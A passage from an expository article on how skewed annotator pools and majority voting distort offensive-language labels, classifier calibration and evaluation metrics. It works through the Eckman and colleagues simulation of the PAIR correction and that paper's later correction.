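*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern by proving that one annotator's influence on a majority vote equals the probability that the other annotators tie, since only then does that annotator's vote decide the outcome. With three annotators, the other two tie with probability 2q(1 − q). If all three become slightly less sensitive, the majority's probability therefore falls 6q(1 − q) times as much as each annotator's. This multiplier is 1.5 when q is 0.5 and drops to 1 when q is about 0.21 or 0.79. Majority voting among three people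 magnifies small shifts when q is between those values and shrinks them when q is outside that range.

Singer and colleagues study the gap in positive labels between two groups of items, such as comments that mention a minority and comments that don't, rather than between two pools. They find that when annotators' biases point the same way, majority voting in a small crowd can increase bias roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of annotators. In their simulation of mostly competent annotators, majority voting amplified the gap when each item had fewer than 15 annotators, and the excess faded with larger crowds. That fading depends on there being a correct label for the crowd to converge on.

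For a rare class, majority voting can make the effect of a skewed pool look smaller in percentage points while removing a larger fraction of the positive labels. If a skewed pool lowers the share of annotators who would flag a text from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least two of three annotators flag it falls from 2.8% to 0.7%. That drop is about two points instead of five, but it removes about three-quarters of the positive majority labels, compared with half of the individual flags.

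Wang and colleagues also found nine datasets whose developers discarded texts on which annotators disagreed, which can magnify a skew further. For the evenly split text with three annotators, the balanced pool is as likely to agree on "offensive" as on "not offensive", so half of such texts that are kept are labelled offensive. The three-to-one pool has a 6.4% chance of agreeing on "offensive" and a 21.6% chance of agreeing on "not offensive", so only 23% of the kept texts are labelled offensive, and the 10-point shift grows to 27 points. The developers of another 27 datasets brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool, so the result also depends on how sensitive those people are.

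### How often annotators split in practice

The pool's make-up matters more if annotators often disagree, and they disagreed on about half of the posts in *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a widely used dataset. It contains 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. The researchers had already run a trial to find people who classified posts accurately, and kept 253 of the 621 who took part.

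In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual labels and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. The labels on each of these posts split two to one, so majority voting discards about one label in six across the training set. Majority voting also led Mathew and colleagues to set aside 919 whole posts, because the three annotators had each chosen a different label.

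Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were disputed only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That is only moderately more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, though Muhumuza and colleagues describe it as a concentration at the boundary between hate speech and offensive. Their significance test was on a different figure, the rate of disagreement by majority label, which was 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so annotators can disagree with it by choosing either a milder label or a more severe one.

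Which disputes matter depends on what the classifier flags. If it flags both hate speech and offensive language, all three annotators agree that those 405 posts should be flagged, and a skewed pool distorts labels among the other 545, where at least one annotator chose "normal". If it flags only hate speech, a small change in the pool could reverse the label on any of the 405.

The shift formula assumes that annotators have different thresholds, not merely that they make mistakes, and HateXplain offers some evidence on this. Its annotators highlighted the words that justified a label of hate speech or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs who had chosen different labels for the same disputed post, dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This ratio was above 0.5 for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the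 same words. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for the labels. However, Mathew and colleagues mention that they could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from someone other than the person who chose the label. Slurs are also obvious words to highlight under either label, which could increase the overlap.

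In the abstract on the conference website, Muhumuza and colleagues state that annotators differ because they hold different values. In the full paper, they say only that the pattern is "consistent with" different thresholds, and concede that they cannot rule out misreading with three annotators per post and no demographic information. For the same reason, nobody can tell from HateXplain whether its pool was skewed. Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, 78 report nothing about annotators' demographics.

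Muhumuza and colleagues also trained BERT on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80.1% of the posts where annotators agreed and 57.9% of those where they disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because on a post with a two-to-one split, one of the three annotators picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. Training instead on the proportion of annotators who chose each label made almost no difference to accuracy (57.7% on disputed posts), but on disputes between hate speech and offensive language it lowered the model's average confidence when wrong from 0.71 to 0.65.

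## Predicting the effect on the classifier and choosing measures that show it

An annotator pool influences a classifier only through the labels it assigns. To predict how far the scores will fall, we need to know how training turns labels into scores.

### From labels to scores

During training, each label adds a penalty that depends on the text's score. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the annotator's answer. If a post's score is q, an "offensive" label costs −log(q) and a "not offensive" label costs −log(1 − q). When a proportion p of annotators flag the post, the average penalty is:

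−p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is zero only where q = p, so the penalty is smallest when the score equals the proportion. For "Whatever you say, boss", which 60% of the forum's members would flag, the average penalty is 0.67 at a score of 0.6, 0.75 at 0.4 and 0.98 at 0.9. If a less sensitive pool flags the post only 40% of the time, the penalty is lowest at a score of 0.4, so a 20-point drop in the labels lowers the score by 0.2.

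In principle, it makes no difference whether the developer trains on the proportion or on individual labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that a randomly drawn label has the same expected penalty as the full proportion. They tested this on 10,000 small images, each labelled by many people. Training on the proportions and training on one random label per image in each pass through the data both gave a calibration error of 0.019, while training on majority votes gave 0.070.

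*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for comments that five people rated for cyberbullying severity. When the raters split three to two over a comment, the probabilities from a classifier trained on label proportions followed the split, while a rescaled baseline put most of its probability on one rating.

Real scores match the expected label only approximately. A close match requires enough data, because a post with three labels can only have an observed proportion of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and training has to average over many similar posts to approach an expected label of 0.6. The model must also be flexible enough to tell different posts apart. If it can't distinguish sarcastic uses of "Whatever you say, boss" from sincere ones, it gives both a score between their proportions.

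Overfitting weakens the link too. A model that trains for too long on the same labels starts to memorise them, and its scores drift towards 0 and 1. The average penalty on test images was 0.50 when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew new random labels for every pass, and 0.67 when they kept the same labels for 50 passes. Kohli (2026) cites evidence in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that language models fine-tuned for classification tend to become overconfident in this way.

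Overconfidence also distorts the shift. If a model doubles the log-odds of every text, proportions of 0.6 and 0.5 become scores of 0.69 and 0.50, so a drop of 0.1 grows to 0.19. Proportions of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.99 and 0.94, so the same drop shrinks to about 0.05.

The average score is easier to predict than individual scores. Almost every classifier has an adjustable constant that raises or lowers all its scores together, and cross-entropy is lowest when the average score on the training texts equals the flagged share of labels. This holds even if the model is too simple to score individual posts correctly. If a skewed pool lowers the flagged share from 53% to 43%, the average score on similar texts should fall by about 0.10, provided training runs long enough to settle the constant but stops before the model overfits.

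When a classifier is trained on majority votes, its score tends towards the probability that the majority label is "offensive", so it shifts by the larger or smaller amounts calculated in the previous section. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) explains that training on the consensus label penalises any probability given to another label, so classifiers put most of their probability on one answer.

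### Which decisions change

Suppose every score falls by d and the forum flags posts that score above 0.5. Decisions change only for posts with true proportions between 0.5 and 0.5 + d. If the threshold is 0.7 and the drop is 0.1, decisions change only for posts between 0.7 and 0.8.

The effect on decisions therefore depends on how many posts lie just above the threshold. Two invented sets of 1,000 posts show this, with a threshold of 0.5 and a skew that lowers every proportion by 0.1. In the first set, the true proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 100 posts lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The number of flagged posts falls from 500 to 400, which changes 10% of decisions. In the second set, 850 posts are below 0.3, 100 are above 0.8, and the other 50 are spread evenly in between. Only 10 posts lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the number flagged falls from 130 to 120, which changes 1% of decisions.

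Of the 3,000 tweets that Eckman and colleagues used, 267 had proportions between 0.4 and 0.6 for offensive language and 360 for hate speech. At a threshold of 0.5, a uniform drop of 0.1 could therefore change at most about 9% of decisions on offensive language and 12% on hate speech. Ordinary forum posts would probably include a smaller share of borderline cases than these tweets, which were chosen to be varied.

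### One example, six measures

The next table shows how two classifiers score five posts. The first classifier learned from a less sensitive pool and scores every post 0.1 too low. The second learned from a pool whose sensitivity varies with the kind of text, like that of the conservative participants in Sap and colleagues' study. It scores posts A and B, which use African American English, 0.15 too high, and posts C, D and E, which express prejudice, 0.1 too low.

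| Post | True proportion | Uniform drop | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first two measures compare scores with proportions. The others need a yes-or-no answer for each post, so here a post counts as offensive if more than half of the target population would flag it, which makes C, D and E offensive. The worked figures assume the uniform drop and a threshold of 0.5.

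- Mean Calibration Bias (MCB) is the absolute difference between the average score and the average proportion. The averages are 0.43 and 0.53, so MCB is 0.10.
- Absolute Calibration Bias (ACB) is the average of the absolute differences for each text. Every post is off by 0.1, so ACB is also 0.10.
- Recall is the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags. It flags D and E but misses C, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67.
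- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are offensive. Both flagged posts are offensive, so precision is 1 and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inoffensive posts that the classifier leaves alone. This is (0.67 + 1) / 2 = 0.83.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen offensive post scores higher than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. All six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 1.

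| Measure | Scores equal to true proportions | Uniform drop | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ACB | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Posts flagged | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

A developer who looked only at AUC would miss the uniform drop. The mixed errors don't show up in MCB, because the scores that are too high cancel out those that are too low. They don't change the number of flagged posts either, although the classifier flags B instead of C.

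The uniform drop changes F1 here only because post C lies just above the threshold. In the second invented set of 1,000 posts, where the same drop changes 1% of decisions, F1 would still be 0.96. According to Eckman and colleagues, F1 can hide shifts that calibration measures show, because F1 depends on yes-or-no predictions.

ACB is never smaller than MCB, and the two are equal when all the errors point the same way. ACB also counts errors that cancel out in MCB, but it needs many annotators per text. If exactly half the population would flag a post, the proportion of annotators who flag it will differ from 0.5 purely by chance, on average by 0.11 with 12 annotators and by 0.25 with three. Even a classifier with perfect scores would therefore have an ACB of 0.11 or 0.25 on such posts. These chance differences largely cancel out in MCB, so it is usable even with one label per text.

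A common alternative, expected calibration error, groups texts by score and compares each group's average score with how often the label is correct. It usually treats the majority label as correct. If 60% of people would flag every post in a group, the majority label is "offensive" for all of them, so a score of 0.6 looks 0.4 too low. Kohli shows that this can be misleading, using sentence pairs with 100 labels each. A model trained on majority votes had a lower error than one trained on the annotators' proportions when judged against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but a higher error when judged against those proportions (0.090 versus 0.031).

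### When the ranking survives

The uniform drop left AUC unchanged because it moved every post by the same amount. Research on learning from noisy labels shows which other shifts preserve the ranking of posts.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the label should have been. A fixed share ρ₊ of "offensive" labels turn into "not offensive", and a fixed share ρ₋ of "not offensive" labels turn into "offensive". To apply this to a skewed pool, we can take the right label to be the one that a randomly chosen member of the target population would have given. A post then doesn't need a single correct answer. Under this kind of noise, a true proportion p becomes:

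ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p

This rises with p as long as the two rates add to less than 1, so the texts stay in the same order. Suppose a pool misses a fifth of the flags that the population would have given and adds none. Every proportion shrinks to 80% of its value. Posts C, D and E fall to 0.44, 0.56 and 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 now misses C. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best threshold for overall accuracy moves from 0.5 to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. In this example the new threshold is 0.4, which flags all three posts again.

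*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that a developer can find the best classifier for AUC or balanced accuracy from such labels without knowing the noise rates. For balanced accuracy, the best threshold is the share of the pool's labels that are flags. If that share is 43%, as with the uniform drop, a threshold of 0.43 flags C, D and E correctly. The paper also gives strong evidence that balanced accuracy is essentially the only yes-or-no measure that can be optimized without knowing the noise rates. Finding the best threshold for F1 generally requires estimating the noise.

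Class-conditional noise differs from a uniform drop because it lowers high proportions more than low ones when annotators miss flags but add none. Both preserve the ranking because the new proportion always rises with the old one. The rule in Eckman and colleagues' simulation has this property too, even with its cut-offs at 0 and 1, so their skewed pools can't change the expected order of the texts, however large the imbalance.

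Real annotator pools can change the order of posts, because their shift may depend on what a text says. Two posts change places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between their true proportions. In the mixed-errors example, the gap between B and C is 0.15, but B rises by 0.15 and C falls by 0.1, a difference of 0.25. This puts B above C, and that one reversed pair lowers AUC from 1 to 0.83.

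In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) analyse label noise that varies from text to text. They first consider errors that are equally likely in either direction on a given text, such as those made by annotators who find it confusing. If fewer than half the labels on each text are wrong, its proportion of positive labels moves towards 0.5 but never crosses it. Decisions therefore stay the same at a threshold of 0.5 but may change at others.

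The ranking may not be preserved either. In one of their examples, the error rate is half the text's true proportion. A text with a true proportion of 0.6 then has an error rate of 0.3, and its proportion becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. A text at 0.9 has an error rate of 0.45 and also ends up at 0.54, so the classifier could no longer tell a borderline post from one that nearly everybody would flag.

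Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking survives if the noise depends on a text's position in the ranking and meets two conditions. Errors must be most common for borderline texts and become no more common towards either end. The rate of missed flags minus the rate of false flags must also not increase as texts become more offensive. A less sensitive pool might meet these conditions if it overlooks mild insults but recognises blatant abuse. It would probably fail to meet them if the most hateful posts used coded phrases that the pool didn't understand.

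Chew and colleagues observe that research on label noise often assumes random or class-conditional errors because the real causes of labelling errors are poorly understood. Studies by Sap and colleagues and by Giorgi and colleagues both found groups that were less sensitive to some texts and more sensitive to others. A developer should therefore test whether the ranking still holds rather than assume it does.

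### Who labels the test set

All the measures so far compare the classifier with the target population. But developers usually test on a held-out part of the labelled data, so the same pool labels both the training set and the test set. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a classifier's true error from its rate of disagreement with possibly faulty labels. A test set labelled by a skewed pool measures only the rate of disagreement.

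Suppose the less sensitive pool also labels posts A to E for the test. Its proportions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7, the same as the scores of the classifier with the uniform drop. That classifier now has an MCB and ACB of 0 and an F1 of 1. A classifier with the correct scores would appear worse, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the wrong one. The classifier with the correct scores would have an MCB of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.80. Its F1 is lower because it flags post C and most of the pool does not.

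More labels from the same pool won't solve this. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) models the average of several labels from a corrupted source as a function of the true proportion plus random error. Extra annotators reduce the random error but don't change the function. Testing on different annotators doesn't help either if they come from the same pool. Kohli repeated the comparison of training methods, using 80 of each text's 100 labels to train and the other 20 to test. This shows that the results don't depend on reusing the same labels, but both groups would share any skew in the original 100.

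AUC behaves differently. Under class-conditional noise, the 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues gives the AUC that a test on individual labels would show:

measured AUC = (1 − u − v) × true AUC + (u + v)/2

Here u is the share of "offensive" test labels that should be "not offensive", and v is the share of "not offensive" labels that should be "offensive". If u is 0 and v is 0.2, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.82, and 0.80 appears as 0.74. The test understates both AUCs but still ranks the classifiers correctly. If the skew depends on the kind of text, the ranking may also be wrong.

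The remedy is to have a sample of the target population label some of the test texts. For MCB, 300 forum members who each label one randomly chosen post are enough to detect a 10-point shift. For ACB, the developer would need many members to label each post.

### Which measures to report

A ranking tool puts the worst posts at the top of a moderator's queue. Moderators need the right order, so AUC is the natural measure, and a uniform drop in scores does no harm. The developer should calculate AUC across all posts together, because separate figures for each kind of text can hide ordering errors between kinds. In the mixed-errors example, the posts in African American English are in the right order among themselves, as are the prejudiced posts, and the only mistake is that B is above C. If moderators read only the first 100 posts each day, the developer should also report how many of the day's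 offensive posts are among them, since AUC gives equal weight to pairs far down the queue.

For an automatic filter, the threshold matters most. The developer should report precision and recall at the threshold in use, along with the number of posts flagged. F1 is less informative because it combines wrongly removed posts and missed abuse in one number, and a less sensitive pool mainly causes missed abuse. Balanced accuracy also combines the two errors, and when offensive posts are rare it can be high even if most of the flagged posts are harmless. MCB or ACB is still worth reporting, because a shift that changes few decisions at 0.5 may change many if the forum later moves its threshold.

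A developer can estimate prevalence, meaning how much offensive language a collection contains, from the average score or from the share of texts flagged. These quantities differ for the five posts, where the average true proportion is 53% but 60% of the posts are offensive to most people. If the developer uses the average score, MCB is the size of the error, and the developer should also report the error's sign to show whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the developer uses the share of texts flagged, they should compare it with the share that most of the population would flag. Researchers who compare two communities need these differences for each community, because a classifier that is right on average could overstate abuse in one and understate it in the other.

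## Simulating skewed pools

If a developer trains one classifier on each of two annotator pools and one classifier gives lower scores, the pools may differ in sensitivity, but they probably also differ in how carefully people work, how tired they are and how well they know the slang. Kern and colleagues could isolate the effect of screen layout because they assigned annotators to layouts at random, but researchers can't randomly assign how easily a person is offended.

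A simulation avoids this problem by using invented annotators. The researcher sets how likely each type of annotator is to flag a text, draws labels at random using those probabilities, and then changes only the mix of types. The researcher also knows the exact make-up of the target population, which is rare in real projects. The drawback is that the invented annotators follow the researcher's rules, whether or not real people behave that way.

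In a simulation presented at a workshop in November 2025, Eckman and colleagues tested whether a skewed pool harms a classifier's calibration and accuracy, and whether PAIR, which copies labels from under-represented annotators, can repair the harm. The results below come from the corrected version of their paper.

### The source tweets

The simulation starts from real labels, so that the invented annotators disagree about roughly the same tweets as real people do. These labels come from the layout experiment by Kern and colleagues, who chose their 3,000 tweets from an older collection of about 25,000. Three people had already sorted each of the chosen tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Kern and colleagues grouped the tweets by those earlier votes and sampled from each group:

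| Earlier votes | Tweets sampled |
|---|---|
| 3 neither | 417 |
| 1 offensive, 2 neither | 417 |
| 2 offensive, 1 neither | 417 |
| 3 offensive | 417 |
| 1 hate speech, 2 neither | 160 |
| 1 hate speech, 2 offensive | 417 |
| 2 hate speech, 1 neither | 97 |
| 2 hate speech, 1 offensive | 417 |
| 3 hate speech | 241 |

The earlier annotators had disagreed about 1,925 (64%) of these tweets. Kern and colleagues used the old votes only to choose tweets. They considered the old task too restrictive because it did not let people label a tweet as both hateful and offensive, and they saw no reason to think the old labels were more correct than new ones.

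The 917 Prolific annotators supplied the new labels in November and December 2022. Each labelled up to 50 tweets for an hourly wage above the federal minimum. Three people labelled each tweet in each of the five layouts, so each tweet has 15 judgements on offensive language and 15 on hate speech. Corrupted data from two annotators reduced the total from 45,000 judgements of each kind to 44,900.

The new annotators agreed more often than the selection might suggest. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data*, an earlier preprint of the simulation study, summarise the proportion of annotators who flagged each tweet, based on 12 of the 15 labels:

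| Label | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.564 | 0.917 |
| Hate speech | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.301 | 0.50 |

About a quarter of the tweets had offensive flags from at least 11 of the 12 annotators, and another quarter had two or fewer. About half the tweets had two or fewer hate-speech flags.

The corrected paper gives 16.7% as the share of hate-speech labels, but this is apparently the median from the table. The actual share is the mean, 30.1%, which agrees with the rates Kern and colleagues found in their five layouts and with the corrected paper's own chart, whose scale runs from 24% to 34%. Hate speech is therefore the less common label in these data, but still makes up about three in ten.

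### Building the pools

Take a tweet that half the annotators found offensive, and a shift size β of 0.2. The simulation handles it in these steps:

1. Pick 12 of the tweet's 15 labels at random. Twelve labels divide evenly into both 6:6 and 9:3, and 15 do not.
2. Calculate p, the proportion of the 12 that are flags. Six of the 12 are flags, so p is 0.5.
3. Lower p by β for type A and raise it by β for type B, within the cut-offs at 0 and 1. This gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.
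4. Draw six new labels for type A and six for type B, each like the toss of a weighted coin. These 12 labels form the balanced pool.
5. Delete three of the type B labels at random, which leaves the two-to-one pool.
6. Add three newly drawn type A labels to make the three-to-one pool.
7. Return to the two-to-one pool and copy each of its three type B labels once. This is the adjusted pool, the one that PAIR produces.

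One possible set of draws for this tweet is:

| Pool | Type A flags | Type B flags | Flagged share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Two-to-one | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 44% | 43% |
| Three-to-one | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 42% | 40% |
| Adjusted | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 (2 of 3, copied) | 50% | 50% |

The draws for a single tweet could easily turn out differently. If step 5 had deleted three flags, type B would have had only one flag left out of three, and the flagged share would have been 33% in both the two-to-one and the adjusted pool. These chance differences largely cancel out over 3,000 tweets.

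Building each pool from the one before it makes the comparisons fairer. Every label in the two-to-one pool also appears in the balanced pool, so the two differ only in the missing type B labels. But the two-to-one pool has 27,000 labels instead of 36,000, and a classifier might do worse because it has less to learn from. The three-to-one pool has 36,000 labels again, so if its classifier does worse than the balanced pool's, a shortage of labels cannot be the reason.

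Eckman and colleagues repeated the procedure for six values of β, from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05. They built separate pools for offensive language and hate speech, which makes 48 sets of labels. Their charts label β as "bias".

The simulation no longer involves the real annotators after step 2. It does not use the demographic information that Kern and colleagues collected about them, and types A and B do not correspond to any group of people in the original experiment.

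The corrected paper describes selecting a training subset of 2,500 tweets in one place but refers to 3,000 elsewhere. The researchers divided the tweets into three parts that total 3,000.

### Training the classifiers

Eckman and colleagues used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. They split the data by tweet rather than by label, so no test tweet appeared in the training data.

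All the classifiers started from RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT. Each label was a separate training example, which gave 24,000 examples for most pools and 18,000 for the two-to-one pool. Training made five passes through the examples in batches of 32, which updated the model 3,750 times for the larger pools and about 2,800 times for the two-to-one pool. The development tweets were used to help choose the best version of each classifier.

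Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same labels produce slightly different classifiers. Eckman and colleagues trained five classifiers, each with a different random seed, on each of 48 sets of labels, for a total of 240. The charts show the average result for each group of five, with shading for the standard deviation. The shading covers only random variation in training, because the researchers drew the labels for each pool once.

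They then measured F1 and MCB, the error in the average score, on the test tweets. The paper presents the results in charts without a table of values, so the figures below are approximate readings from the charts.

### Results for offensive language

The flagged share of labels followed the formula for the expected shift. At every β, it was similar in the balanced and adjusted pools. It was lower in the two skewed pools and fell further as β grew. The chart's scale runs from 44% to 56%, so the largest gap between pools was probably about 12 points.

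That size is plausible. At β = 0.30, the formula gives a three-to-one pool a gap of 15 points for tweets clear of the cut-offs and 7.5 points for tweets at 0% or 100%. The real tweets are a mixture.

The classifiers' average scores shifted too. MCB stayed low for the balanced pool at every β, but it was higher for the skewed pools and grew with β, on a scale that ends at 0.12. The largest error in the average score was therefore about as big as the largest drop in the labels, as we would expect from training with cross-entropy. A researcher who used the worst of these classifiers to estimate how much offensive language the tweets contained would get an average of about 44% when it should be about 56%.

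The adjusted pool's classifiers had almost the same MCB as the balanced pool's, so copying the missing type B labels restored the average score.

F1 was much less informative. Eckman and colleagues saw no strong differences in F1 between the pools at any β, on a chart whose scale runs from 0.80 to 0.92. A developer who compared the four kinds of classifier by F1 alone could have concluded that the pool's make-up did not matter. F1 probably varied little because few of these tweets were close enough to the threshold for a lower score to change the decision.

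F1 fell as β rose in every pool, including the balanced one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the labels becoming harder to predict. The cut-offs probably contribute, because even in the balanced pool they introduce mild disagreement about tweets that everyone flagged.

In the preprint by Eckman and colleagues, AUC followed the same pattern as F1. This fits the earlier finding that pools built with this rule, however skewed, cannot change the expected order of the texts.

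### Results for hate speech

For hate speech, by contrast, the flagged share rose with β in the balanced and adjusted pools, as expected when many tweets start near 0. The skewed pools still had lower flagged shares than the balanced pool.

MCB showed no clear pattern. For β between 0.10 and 0.20, classifiers from the balanced pool, which matched the population, had a higher (worse) average MCB than those from the other three pools. The adjusted pool had no advantage in F1 either, on a scale from 0.76 to 0.88. Eckman and colleagues conclude that PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy for hate speech. They say that the adjusted classifiers roughly tracked the balanced ones on MCB, but also that they performed much like the skewed ones, which suggests that the lines on the chart are close together or cross.

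They suspect that hate speech was too rare for the mix of annotators to matter much, and note that calibration measures can be less reliable for rare classes. Rarity is a weaker explanation if hate speech makes up 30% of the labels instead of 16.7%, because the balanced pool should then have had more than 10,000 hate-speech labels.

The cut-offs could explain part of the result. According to the formula in the corrected paper, MCB compares the scores with p, the proportion of the original 12 annotators who flagged each tweet. For tweets that nobody flagged, the balanced pool ends up further above p than a skewed pool does, so a skewed pool could do better. The preprint instead describes a comparison with the balanced pool's own labels, which would remove this advantage.

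Neither explanation accounts for the adjusted pool. Its classifiers also had a lower MCB, although the pool has the same expected share of flags as the balanced pool and uses the same type A labels. The difference must come from something other than the mix of annotators, such as which type B labels the random deletion removed. The results for the full set of tweets do not allow a reliable ranking of the pools, so they do not show that a skewed pool is better for detecting hate speech.

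### The contested tweets

In the main simulation, β is the same for every tweet. Eckman and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because an annotator's background probably matters more when a tweet is ambiguous. They cite psychology research from the 1970s in which people relied more on personal rules of thumb when information was unclear.

They therefore trained and tested the classifiers again, using only tweets with a proportion between 0.4 and 0.6, which are those that five, six or seven of the 12 annotators flagged. This left 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech. The restriction also keeps the probabilities from reaching the cut-offs. Even with β at 0.30, the lowest probability for type A is about 0.12 and the highest for type B is about 0.88.

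For both tasks, the flagged share was now stable in the balanced and adjusted pools and fell as β rose in the skewed ones. The chart scale runs from 35% to 50% for offensive language and from 33% to 50% for hate speech. The formula predicts a drop from about 50% to about 35% in the three-to-one pool at the highest β.

| Result | All tweets | Contested tweets |
|---|---|---|
| MCB, offensive language | Higher for skewed pools, growing with β | Higher for skewed pools |
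| MCB, hate speech | Unstable, with the balanced pool worst for β from 0.10 to 0.20 | Signs that it is higher for skewed pools |
| Top of the MCB scale | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| F1 scale, offensive language | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| F1 scale, hate speech | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The odd result for hate speech disappeared, which was the main change. The balanced and adjusted pools performed similarly, and both did better than the skewed pools. Eckman and colleagues read this as support for their view that rarity had caused the odd result. It supports the cut-off explanation equally well, because limiting the tweets to those near an even split removes both the rarity and the cut-offs.

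F1 was far lower than before, as expected for tweets on which people divide almost evenly. It is also a poor guide to how the pools differ in this rerun, because the two versions of the paper describe it in nearly opposite ways. In the preprint, Eckman and colleagues found that the balanced and adjusted pools had higher F1 scores for offensive language but saw no clear pattern for hate speech. In the corrected version, they saw no difference for offensive language and signs that these pools had an advantage for hate speech.

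The MCB effect is surprisingly small. If the scores had fallen as far as the labels did, MCB should have reached about 0.15 in the three-to-one pool, three times the top of the chart's scale. The classifiers may not have trained for long enough. If the researchers kept the same settings and divided the tweets in the same proportions, the classifiers for offensive language learned from about 178 tweets and stopped after about 335 adjustments. The settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first 500 adjustments, so training would have ended before the rate reached its full value. A barely trained classifier may give every tweet a score near 0.5, which is close to the true average for these tweets. The rerun is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

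### The correction

Earlier versions of the paper called their calibration measure Absolute Calibration Bias (ACB) and gave its formula, but the charts showed MCB, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Narjes Tahaei found the mistake. In the corrected version, Eckman and colleagues thank Tahaei and explain that the measure "was not calculated as described". They kept the calculation, changed the measure's name and formula to match it, and added the real ACB in an appendix. The results in the body of the paper did not change.

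The uncorrected paper is still in circulation because the ACL Anthology, the online archive that published the study, keeps originals online and in its full conference volumes, although it intends revisions to be read in their place (*Requesting Corrections*, 2025). Readers can recognise an older version by its main results, which appear under the name ACB.

The numbers did not change, but they now mean something weaker. In the preprint, Eckman and colleagues explained that a low value meant a classifier's probabilities matched the true frequencies. A low MCB means only that the average probability matched the average frequency.

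The new appendix, which covers only offensive language, suggests that the individual scores were less accurate than the averages. ACB increased with β, on a scale from 0.12 to 0.24. Eckman and colleagues say that its pattern closely mirrors that of F1, not MCB, so the error apparently grew in every pool, with no clear difference between the skewed pools and the balanced one. Some of this error is unavoidable chance error from having only 12 labels per tweet.

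Their explanation for the increase is hard to follow. They suggest that a larger β pushes the proportions towards 0 and 1, and that the classifier predicts these extreme values more confidently, so its predictions end up closer to the proportions. But that would make ACB fall, and it rose. The rule also moves a balanced pool's expected proportions away from 0 and 1, and this shift may be a simpler explanation. If everyone originally flagged a tweet and β is 0.30, the balanced pool teaches the classifier a score of about 0.85, which is 0.15 below the original proportion of 1. For a tweet that nobody flagged, the score is about 0.15 too high. ACB counts both errors in full, while in MCB they offset each other.

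The finding that skewed pools lower the average score for offensive language still holds after the correction. The stronger claim, that a balanced or adjusted pool also gives more accurate scores for individual tweets, now has less support. As further evidence, the preprint reports that expected calibration error gave results similar to those of the main measure, but the corrected version leaves out expected calibration error.

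## Checking a simulation for effects of its own design

A simulation's rules fix some of its results in advance. Eckman and colleagues made type A annotators less likely to flag a tweet, so a pool with too many of them was bound to flag fewer tweets. The rules did not guarantee that the classifiers' average scores would also drop, or that F1 would barely change, so those are real findings. Other results are harder to classify, such as the balanced pool's poor MCB for hate speech, which might come from the mix of annotators or from the cut-offs, the benchmark or chance. A researcher can check by calculating the effect each would have by itself, or by changing one and running the simulation again.

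### The benchmark

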